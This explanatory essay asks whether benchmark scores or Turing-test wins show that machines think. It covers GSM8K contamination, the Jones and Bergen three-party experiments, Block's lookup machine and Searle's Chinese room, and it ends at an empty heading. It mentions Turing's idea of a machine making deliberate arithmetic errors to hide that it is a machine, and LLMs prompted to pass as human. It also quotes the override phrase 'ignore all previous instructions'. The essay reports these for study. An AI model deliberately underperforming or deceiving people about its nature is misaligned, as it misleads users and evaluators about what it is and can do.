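# Can benchmark results show that a machine thinks, and what would count as artificial general intelligence?

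## What a test score can and cannot be evidence for

Researchers judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly by testing them. A system answers a fixed set of questions, software marks the answers, and researchers compare the percentage correct with other systems' scores and often with a human baseline, the score of some group of people on the same test. On most tests built to measure reasoning, the best systems now do as well as people or better. Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that in September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with broad, human-level intelligence, might have arrived or be imminent with its new model Astra. Whether test results could support that statement depends on what a test score is evidence for.

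### Models, benchmarks and harnesses

Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. A reasoning model is an LLM with extra training to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

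A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The practice dates from the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA, tired of grand promises, began to judge projects on shared datasets with test items that the developers had not seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recount this history in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They find it ironic that researchers now use benchmark scores to support claims about general capabilities, because DARPA wanted to move from talk of general intelligence to narrow, concrete problems. MNIST, an early benchmark, tests whether a program can identify handwritten digits. Current methods get about 99.87% of them right, so the test no longer separates good systems from better ones, a condition known as saturation.

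A harness is the software that determines what a model sees, remembers and can do during a benchmark test. It may let the model search the web or run programs. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favour testing the whole system, tools included, but they admit that this has an awkward consequence, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

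### Four claims about one score

In 2021, for example, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems meant to diagnose where language models fail at multi-step reasoning. In a typical problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624). The largest models of the time did badly. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 92.0%.

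Someone who hears that a model scored 92% might conclude any of the following:

- It gives right answers on this test.
- It has a general capability, here the ability to solve school mathematics problems, including ones that nobody has published.
- It reaches its answers by a process like the one a person uses.
- It is generally intelligent.

People can infer a schoolchild's wider abilities from a test score without much risk, because the child has not read thousands of test papers with the answers attached and has the same kind of brain as other children who did well at arithmetic. Neither is true of a machine. In 2024, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made this point in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, saying that a machine with a given score on a human exam may not be able to do what a person with that score can do.

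The score nearly settles whether the model gives right answers on the test, but it also depends on the software that runs and marks the test. When Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested many models on GSM8K for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, their software took the last number in each reply as the answer, so it could mark a correct answer in an odd format as wrong. They also raised the reply limit from 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,000, because the default cut some models off in the middle of their working. Marking a subset of replies by hand did not change the findings much.

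Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, whereas the public cares whether a system can do mathematics because that determines whether it can file their taxes. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out the assumptions needed to infer a capability from a score. A score estimates how a model would do on new problems from the same source if the test items are independent of the model, randomly sampled from that source, and numerous enough. Applying the result to other tests also requires that performance hold up when the problems and the scoring change. Applying it to the task itself further requires that the test represent what the task involves, which is part of what psychologists call construct validity.

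The independence condition is most obviously at risk. LLMs learn from huge amounts of internet text, and GSM8K has been public since 2021. If the training data includes test items or close copies of them, the benchmark is contaminated. A model that has stored 624 as the answer to the problem about James can produce it without multiplying.

### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

A high score on GSM8K therefore has at least two explanations. The model may work its answers out, by steps that would also carry it through problems it has never met (call this reasoning, for the moment). Or it may reproduce memorised answers. How far the score should move someone who is undecided depends on the likelihood ratio, the probability of the score if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives:

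odds after the test = odds before the test × P(score if reasoning) / P(score if memorised)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a high score on the published test has a probability of 0.9 if the model reasons and 0.8 if it has memorised the answers. The ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so someone who started at even odds now has odds of 1.125 to 1 in favour of reasoning. The high score has raised the probability that the model reasons only from 50 percent to 1.125/2.125, or about 53 percent.

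Now suppose the model takes a test of fresh problems, where the probability of a high score is 0.85 if it reasons and 0.1 if it has only memorised answers to the old ones. The likelihood ratio is 8.5, so even odds that it reasons become a probability of about 89 percent. This test is better evidence than the first, even though a reasoning model is slightly less likely to do well on it, because a memorising model would probably fail.

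| Observation (illustrative figures) | Probability if reasoning | Probability if memorised | Ratio | Belief in reasoning, from 50% | Belief in reasoning, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, published test | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.125 | 53% | 11% |
| Low score, published test | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 33% | 5% |
| High score, fresh problems | 0.85 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% | 49% |
| Low score, fresh problems | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 14% | 2% |

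The last column is for a sceptic who initially thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the model was reasoning. The results on the fresh problems raise that estimate to about one in two. Two people who start with different estimates can therefore agree on every figure about the test and still disagree about the model afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues ran a real version of this experiment. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models, and kept the new set, GSM1k, private. A lower score on GSM1k would prove little if its problems were harder. Researchers who had earlier rebuilt ImageNet, a famous image-recognition benchmark, found that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, and they attributed the drop mainly to subtle differences in how they had collected the pictures. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked whether their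 new problems were comparable to the old ones. People picked out the one new problem among five 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so GSM1k is slightly easier, if anything.

The models with the largest drops scored 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Chance would seldom move a 90% score on 1,205 problems by more than two points. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K problems tended to drop further, which suggests that they had partly memorised them. The leading models at the time scored nearly the same on both sets.

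Some results fit neither explanation neatly. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6% and still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had apparently done some memorising and some learning. Many models have probably done both, and a calculation with only two hypotheses will misdescribe them. GSM1k also cannot exclude a third possibility. Its writers deliberately imitated GSM8K, so a model that had learned only the stock forms of the school word problem would do well on both. The result is good evidence that the leading models could solve new problems of this type, which is a much smaller claim than that they could do mathematics in general.

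### Process and breadth

Success on fresh problems is much weaker evidence that a model works as a person does. A model that calculates correctly by the method children learn at school and one that does so by a method no human uses will both do well on GSM1k. A high score is therefore about equally likely whether the process is humanlike or not (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and another thousand problems of the same sort would not change that.

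Evidence about how a model reaches its answers has to come from something other than its scores, such as the computations inside the network. A model's methods form during training rather than being written by developers, who mostly do not know what they are. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced some of these methods in its model Claude. Claude did arithmetic along parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and another determining its final digit. When asked how it had got the answer, however, Claude described the ordinary school method. Neither its correct answers nor its own explanation could have revealed the parallel paths.

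General intelligence requires a broad range of abilities, and a mathematics test measures very few of them. Musser points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties that they think a generally intelligent system needs, including perception, attention, memory and social cognition. GSM8K directly tests perhaps two of the ten, reasoning and problem solving.

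*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models struggled with tasks in constructed languages, although models such as GPT-4 had done well on the usual benchmarks (92.0% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 86.4% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning). The paper rejects the objection that puzzles about invented languages have nothing to do with reasoning, on the grounds that much of what people call reasoning involves abstraction that is sensitive to meaning. It suggests instead that the benchmarks may be poor measures of reasoning. The GSM8K score did not indicate that such tasks would be hard, though GPT-4 is an old model by now and newer ones may find them easier.

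On some accounts, a system can have broad abilities without using humanlike processes. Burnell and colleagues define their faculties by what a system can accomplish and leave open how. On their view, Claude's odd way of doing sums would not count against its being generally intelligent, and doing them exactly as humans do would not count much in its favour.

### Where the term AGI comes from

The term "artificial general intelligence" was defined without regard to mechanism from the beginning. Its first known use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 draft paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland about technologies that might upset the military balance between states. Gubrud meant AI systems that at least matched the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could gain general knowledge, reason with it, and replace people "in essentially any phase of industrial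 or military operations". They did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious. Burnell and colleagues credit him with the term, but their quotation of his definition omits "industrial or military", which makes the definition sound broader than it was.

The phrase spread from a different source. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative and asked friends for a better one, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, and he gave the same account of Legg's part in a 2013 MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date the suggestion to 2001 and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. They date the book to 2007, while Goertzel dates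 it to 2005. According to Mitchell, the term appealed to computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to broadly capable, humanlike machines. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He was less happy with the word "general", since every real system is better at some kinds of problem than at others, and he thought nobody had a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" meant.

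## Turing's imitation game and what passing it shows

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing begins with the question "Can machines think?" but declines to settle it by defining its terms. He argues that if "think" means whatever people ordinarily mean by it, the question should be answered by an opinion poll, which he considers absurd. He replaces the question with one about a game.

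### The game and the forecast

A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's place. In the version that people now call the Turing test, the interrogator talks to a machine and a person of either sex, and both try to pass as the human.

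The players exchange only text, so the machine is not penalized for lacking a face or a voice. The interrogator may ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the player declines to write, a chess problem, and the sum 34957 + 70764. After about thirty seconds the player answers 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but later in the paper he writes that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it is a machine.

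Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He thought this would take about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, half his estimate for the Encyclopaedia Britannica. He called the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

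Turing's 70% figure was part of a forecast, though people often treat it as the pass mark. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists two other ways of scoring the game. One requires interrogators to do no better than chance, and the other compares their error rate with that in the original game between a man and a woman. Turing did not specify how many games a machine should play. By 1952 he had become more cautious and thought success in an unrestricted game was at least 100 years away.

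### Consciousness and originality

Much of the paper answers objections. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had done so. Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this means the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would be true of other people, yet everyone politely assumes that they think.

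Turing compared his game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks the machine why its sonnet mentions a summer's day rather than a spring day. The machine answers that "a spring day" would not scan. It agrees that "a winter's day" would scan, but says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss answers like these as an easy contrivance. He admitted that consciousness was mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve that mystery before judging the game.

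This reply is incomplete. Other people, unlike machines, have the same kind of brain as the person judging them, so someone can doubt that a talking machine thinks without doubting that other people do.

Ada Lovelace had raised a different objection a century earlier. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, because a person can know a program's rules without having worked out their consequences. He also proposed building a simple "child" machine and teaching it, and he remarked that the teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside it. The same is true of LLMs, which refutes the claim that machines can do only what someone knows how to order, though a machine could produce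 something new without thinking.

### A definition of thinking, or evidence for it

Early readers often took Turing to be redefining thinking. *Can Machines Think?*, one of the early replies, describes him as substituting a definition based on a machine's ability to play the game. If that is right, playing well enough is all it takes for something to count as thinking, and no further evidence is needed.

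Turing's own remarks fit poorly with reading the game as a definition of thinking. He conceded that a machine might think very differently from a person and do poorly in the game, but he replied only that nobody need worry about this if a machine did well. He therefore treated success as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, whereas a definition would also have to cover thinkers that fail. In a 1952 radio broadcast, which *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes, he said, "I don’t want to give a definition of thinking".

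The philosopher James Moor argued that the game is an inductive test. In his view, passing it gives good evidence that a machine thinks, but later discoveries can overturn that evidence, such as finding that a hidden person typed the replies. *The Turing Test*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that the evidence is stronger when the games are longer and more numerous, and when the interrogators and human players are more skilled.

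If passing the imitation game defines thinking, the definition is refuted by one conceivable machine that passes without thinking, such as a machine that looks up every reply in an impossibly large table. If no such machine could exist in practice, the example does not undermine the weaker claim that passing is inductive evidence of thinking. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely a machine is to pass if it thinks than if it doesn't, so passing is good evidence only if it is hard to do without thinking.

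### Seagulls, teddy bears and robots

The cognitive scientist Robert French agreed that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but he thought the test almost useless. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he imagines an island where the only flying animals are Nordic seagulls. Its philosophers agree to certify a machine as flying only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets and bats would all fail. French argued that Turing's test is similarly narrow because it tests for intelligence as humans practise it.

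French's argument depends on questions he calls subcognitive, which draw on the unconscious associations people build up over a lifetime. An interrogator might ask both players to rate "Flugly" from 0 to 10 as a name for a child's teddy bear, and then as the surname of a glamorous film star. Or she might ask them to rate dry leaves as hiding places. No definition of dry leaves mentions that children hide in piles of them, but most people see the connection. The interrogator asks a sample of people the same questions beforehand, then identifies as human the player whose answers are closer to their average. French argued that banning such questions would not help the machine, because ordinary questions about jokes or poetry rely on the same associations. He concluded that only a machine that had experienced the world as people do could pass.

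In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), the computer scientist Peter Turney tried to answer some of these questions with a search engine. He counted how often words appeared near one another on about 350 million web pages, using a method he had fixed before he saw any results. Words beginning with "Flu" appeared near "bear" on 421 of 508,833 pages that mentioned teddy bears, but near "actress" on only one of 12,216 pages that mentioned glamorous actresses. On a scale from 1 to 10, this made Flugly a 10 as a name for a teddy bear and a 1 for a film star, much as French had said. It scored only 2 for an accountant in a W. C. Fields comedy, for which French thought it a good name. Turney chose the search terms himself, and his search would also have matched names like "Fluffy", which may explain much of the teddy bear's high score. Still, the results showed that what people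 write reflects their associations, and that a program with no body can recover some of them.

Another cognitive scientist, Stevan Harnad, wanted a harder test. French's survey *The Turing Test* (2000) describes Harnad's view that a machine's symbols have meaning only if they are grounded, at least partly, in its dealings with the outside world. In his Total Turing Test, the interrogator can see and touch the candidates, and the machine has to be a robot that people cannot tell from a human in anything it says or does. Harnad thought typed conversation made it too easy to read meaning into the replies, but that requiring a neuron-for-neuron copy of the brain might demand features that have nothing to do with thought.

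French thought the robot was unnecessary because typed questions could already test for bodily experience, for example by asking whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like pins and needles or like cold water. An LLM without a robot body fails Harnad's test immediately, but this counts against its thinking only if Harnad is right about meaning, which no imitation game can establish. Turing cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that education needs only some channel of communication between teacher and pupil. But Keller could feel and move, so she is not an example of a mind formed from text alone.

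### ELIZA and the early contests

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that followed simple rules to imitate a psychiatrist. Some users credited it with human qualities, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect. Kenneth Colby's program PARRY used a large stock of prepared routines to imitate a man with paranoid schizophrenia, and Colby claimed that it had passed a kind of Turing test. Weizenbaum replied with a tasteless joke that he could imitate an autistic infant with an electric typewriter that hummed and never answered. He meant that the right choice of character can excuse almost any failing in a program.

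From 1991 the Loebner Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to pass an unrestricted test, and a smaller prize for the best entry. Its early rules limited the topics, banned trick questions and barred computer scientists from judging, but the programs were still easy to detect. Occasionally a program did well. PC Therapist fooled half of its judges in 1991, and Eugene Goostman fooled a third in 2014. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these trials were too small to show how a program would do against an average interrogator.

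### Jones and Bergen's experiments

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much larger test. They released the results as a preprint in 2025 and published them, with a further experiment, in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. In some earlier studies, the interrogator talked to one partner and said whether it was human. GPT-4o convinced 77% of interrogators in one such study. Jones and Bergen used Turing's three-party design, in which the interrogator can compare a machine directly with a person and knows that exactly one of them is human. They also preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

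The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with the human witness and the machine side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, in messages of at most 300 characters, and then chose one as the human. The software delayed the machine's replies so that speed would not expose it. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages.

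Jones and Bergen told all the LLMs that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. The prompt also included the rules and some recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B were also given a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose the persona and the two models that had done best in a pilot study of five prompts and seven LLMs. The baselines were ELIZA and GPT-4o, which played only without the persona.

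| Machine | Chosen as the human, all games | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

If interrogators could not tell the difference, they would choose the machine as the human about half the time. With the persona, GPT-4.5 was chosen significantly more often than the real person in both groups. The result for LLaMa is less certain. The undergraduates chose it in 49 of 108 games, which is not significantly below half, but with so few games the true rate could be as low as 36%. ELIZA's low score shows that participants were not just guessing.

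These figures also show how modest Turing's forecast was. Even without the persona, interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 in 64% of games and LLaMa in 62%, both within his limit of 70%, although the undergraduates' accuracy alone was slightly above it. ELIZA, a 1960s program, missed the limit by only seven points.

Jones and Bergen ran another preregistered experiment with 15-minute games to find out whether five minutes was too short. It had 205 Prolific participants and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games (89 of 150) and LLaMa won 56% (84 of 151), while ELIZA won 17% (16 of 95). GPT-5's win rate was only just significantly above 50%.

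### From passing to thinking

This result is weak evidence that machines think, let alone that AGI has arrived, though some people draw both conclusions. GPT-4.5 won twice as often with the persona as without it, but it was the same network both times, and an instruction to be shy and use slang is very unlikely to have doubled its intelligence. The scores also don't rank the systems by what they can do. GPT-4o can write programs and explain a physics problem, whereas ELIZA follows a short script, yet the two did about equally well. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

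The conversations help explain this. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they gave reasons for their choices, they most often mentioned style, such as a typing error, or the flow of the conversation. A witness not knowing something was one of the reasons that most often accompanied a correct choice. According to *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen thinks the models won by making mistakes as a person would rather than by showing what they knew. He says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

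The test measures how well a player fits the interrogator's idea of a person and avoids the interrogator's idea of an AI, so a machine can outscore a human without being more human. Those ideas change as people get used to chatbots, so a transcript that wins one year might lose the next. The human witnesses had no persona to play, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

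A machine without human experience did pass the test, contrary to French's prediction, at least in short conversations with ordinary people. Questions about human experience were among the least effective at identifying the machine, probably because LLMs have read so much about things like falling in love and the feel of the wind. But French's other claim, that the test detects human ways of being intelligent and not intelligence in general, fits the results well.

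There is a serious case that the imitation game is a demanding test. In the 1960s the philosopher Keith Gunderson objected that a machine might win through the single skill of playing the game, but a later critic replied that this would take a very wide range of other abilities. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought people underestimated the test because they did not imagine how hard an interrogator could press. An interrogator can change the subject, return to an earlier answer or invent a situation that nobody has written about, so a machine cannot pass by repeating memorised replies, as it might on a published benchmark. Jones and Bergen add that a good style is not enough to win, though a bad one can lose the game, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game.

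This shows that the winning models could hold a coherent conversation on subjects they did not choose, which no program could do reliably when Dennett was writing. It is weaker evidence that they think, because most of these interrogators did not ask demanding questions. Dennett's test is difficult because of what the interrogator could ask, and passing it shows little about how a model would have answered questions that nobody asked.

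Longer games would give interrogators more chances to ask such questions, but the evidence so far that this helps is mixed. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa won 65% of the short games and 56% of the 15-minute ones, and ELIZA's win rate fell from 27% to 17%. Each drop is small enough to be due to chance. In the short games, interrogators who talked to LLaMa for longer were right more often, but in the 15-minute experiment the number of messages made no difference. Jones and Bergen suggest trying games of an hour or more.

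They also suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying interrogators for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback. Ordinary familiarity with chatbots does not seem to be enough, since participants who knew more about LLMs or used chatbots more often were no better at spotting them. But an expert might identify the machine by a method that has little to do with whether it thinks. Interrogators who tried "ignore all previous instructions", a stock phrase for getting a chatbot to disregard its prompt, were among the most accurate. A model that responds by disregarding its prompt can be identified as a machine, even though it may understand a sonnet well.

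Expert judges would make the game better evidence of thinking if, like Turing's examiner, they asked follow-up questions that are hard to answer without understanding. This would not require the machine to pretend to be human, and dropping that requirement would also meet French's complaint, because a machine would no longer fail for having odd opinions about the names of teddy bears.

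## Same behaviour, different inner workings

Even an expert interrogator can judge the machine only by its typed replies. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no replies, however many or however good, guarantee that the machine producing them thinks. He defended psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing behind it. On this view, two systems could respond identically to everything anyone might say to them, even if only one of them was intelligent. By "intelligent" Block meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than others.

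### The lookup machine

Block first improved the view he meant to attack. He removed the human judge from the definition of intelligence, because including one makes intelligence depend on how gullible judges are, and ELIZA had shown that they can be very gullible. He also required only the capacity to reply sensibly, rather than actual sensible replies, because people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid are still intelligent. The improved view is that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

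He then described a machine that converses by looking up its replies. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Suppose a large team lists every one in which the second speaker's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores the list in the machine. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up.

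The argument then runs:

1. If intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, whatever has that capacity is intelligent.
2. The lookup machine has that capacity, for an hour or for any other period its builders choose.
3. The lookup machine is not intelligent.
4. Therefore intelligence is not just the capacity to reply sensibly.

A critic has to reject the second or third premise. One objection to the second is that the machine fails as soon as a conversation runs longer than its table covers. Block replied that people have limits too, since few could keep up a conversation for ninety years.

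In support of the third premise, Block wrote that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant play is not evidence that he is brilliant himself. Block thought that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people built it, so he rejected the objection that every program merely displays its programmers' intelligence.

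The lookup machine's defect is that its processing is too simple, not that its answers are borrowed. Block added that it would be just as unintelligent if its table had come about by a cosmic accident. He could not say what richer processing intelligence requires, but he did not think he had to. People can reject a definition of life that implies paper clips are alive without having a better one. He also did not require the processing to be humanlike. He thought it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent just because their psychology worked differently from ours.

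### The size of the table

The table would be impossibly large. Suppose a conversation lasts 200 words, about a minute of speech, and only ten words would be acceptable at each point. There are 10 possible first words, 100 possible two-word openings, and 10²⁰⁰ possible conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so storing one conversation per atom would need the atoms of 10¹²⁰ such universes. Storing only one reply to each remark would save space, because only the interrogator's choices would multiply. If the interrogator contributes half the words, that leaves 10¹⁰⁰ branches, or 10²⁰ for every atom. Block roughly estimated 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences for an hour's conversation.

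Daniel Dennett pressed this objection at a conference in 1978. Block reports that Dennett was willing to define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, provided the system avoids an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the resources it needs. The lookup machine fails that condition. Dennett also complained that philosophers were arguing about imaginary counterexamples.

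In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepted that Block's machine is conceivable, so passing the Turing test does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he argued that passing can come extremely close to proving that a machine is not looking up its answers in a table.

His argument has two steps. The first is to infer a general capacity from a sample of conversations. Suppose a machine has the capacity if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. A judge picks *k* conversations at random, and the machine replies sensibly in more than three quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity would do this well is below e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

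The second step shows that such a broad capacity cannot come from a table. English carries about five bits of information per word, equivalent to 32 equally likely choices, and every extra bit doubles the size of the table. Shieber estimated that the universe could store about 10¹²⁰ bits, and raised this to 10²⁰⁰ to be generous. Since log₂ 10²⁰⁰ is about 670, a table of that size would cover only about 670 bits of conversation, or 140 words. Even 10¹²⁰⁰ bits would cover only about 800 words. Shieber also calculated in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) that a smaller machine, a mile in radius and storing a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, could cover less than six seconds of conversation.

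### What Block can answer

Block anticipated much of this. He was criticising a definition, so it did not matter whether anyone could build the machine. He also pointed out that Dennett's extra condition concerns how the machine produces its replies, so anyone who adds it has already accepted that internal processing matters.

Block offered a second counterexample that avoids the combinatorial explosion, a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the movement of every particle in that person's body. He thought this machine was arguably unintelligent too. This claim is much harder to believe than the one about the lookup table, and Shieber reports that Block later said it went too far. Block also suggested that if matter were infinitely divisible, the table might fit in a space the size of a head. Shieber answered that current physics limits how much information any region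 can hold, however finely matter divides.

Block's most practical answer was that a machine need not be perfect. People misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject, so a fairly small table combined with tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people. Shieber's calculation does not rule out such a hybrid. It also assumes that the judge samples from all possible conversations, whereas the interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiments mostly made small talk, which is much easier to prepare for.

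A long, searching conversation is still excellent evidence against a pure lookup table, which would almost certainly fail. It is weaker evidence against a machine that combines stored fragments with a few general rules. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that did well in Jones and Bergen's games, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. By Shieber's method, a table of that size could cover only about the first nine words of a conversation. The model cannot have been looking up whole conversations, though it may have relied heavily on stock phrases.

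Dennett and Shieber argue that a machine could not pass the Turing test by looking up memorised answers, because there are too many possible conversations to store. Their argument doesn't apply to a published benchmark such as GSM8K, whose answers would fit in a table of about 8,500 rows.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued more broadly that running a program is never enough for understanding. He was responding to Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a hamburger burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. A reader can infer that he did not eat it, although the story does not say so, and Schank's programs could make such inferences.

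Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that people hand in, recognising them only by their shapes. He does not know that the incoming symbols are stories and questions, or that the ones he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands nothing of the stories. Searle concluded that a program has syntax (rules for arranging symbols) but no semantics (meaning).

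According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that nothing inside the man can understand Chinese unless he does, which is open to doubt. Someone who memorised a chess program as rules for shuffling numbers could win games without knowing that chess existed, and it would be reasonable to say that a process in his head played chess well. Searle would reply that playing well is not understanding, and that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that its answers are right. He disputes that inference from right answers to understanding. Neither side has an argument that the other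 has to accept.

In the robot reply, the computer is inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so its symbols have causal connections with hamburgers and restaurants. Searle answered that adding these connections concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the legs, but he does not know this and sees only more Chinese writing. This shows that the man does not learn what the symbols mean, but it leaves open whether the robot does, which is the question the systems reply raised.

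Block and Searle both describe something that gives good answers without understanding them, but they draw different conclusions. Block attacked behaviourism, which explains the mind in terms of behaviour and the capacity for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle meant to refute functionalism, which identifies a mental state by its causal role, whether neurons or transistors play that role. Block's argument rules out thought in one very simple kind of program and leaves open whether other programs think. Searle's applies to every program, including one with a short rulebook and very rich processing, so the objection that Block's table would be impossibly large doesn't answer Searle.

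Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines. He held that thought depends on the physical causal powers of the brain, which a program does not reproduce, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anything wet. He agreed that if a robot behaved like a person, it would be rational to assume it had a mind until one learned that it was running a formal program. On his view, neither a better test score nor the discovery of more elaborate computation inside an LLM could show that the program gives it understanding, whereas on Block's view such a discovery could matter a great deal.

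### Two ways of explaining away a mind

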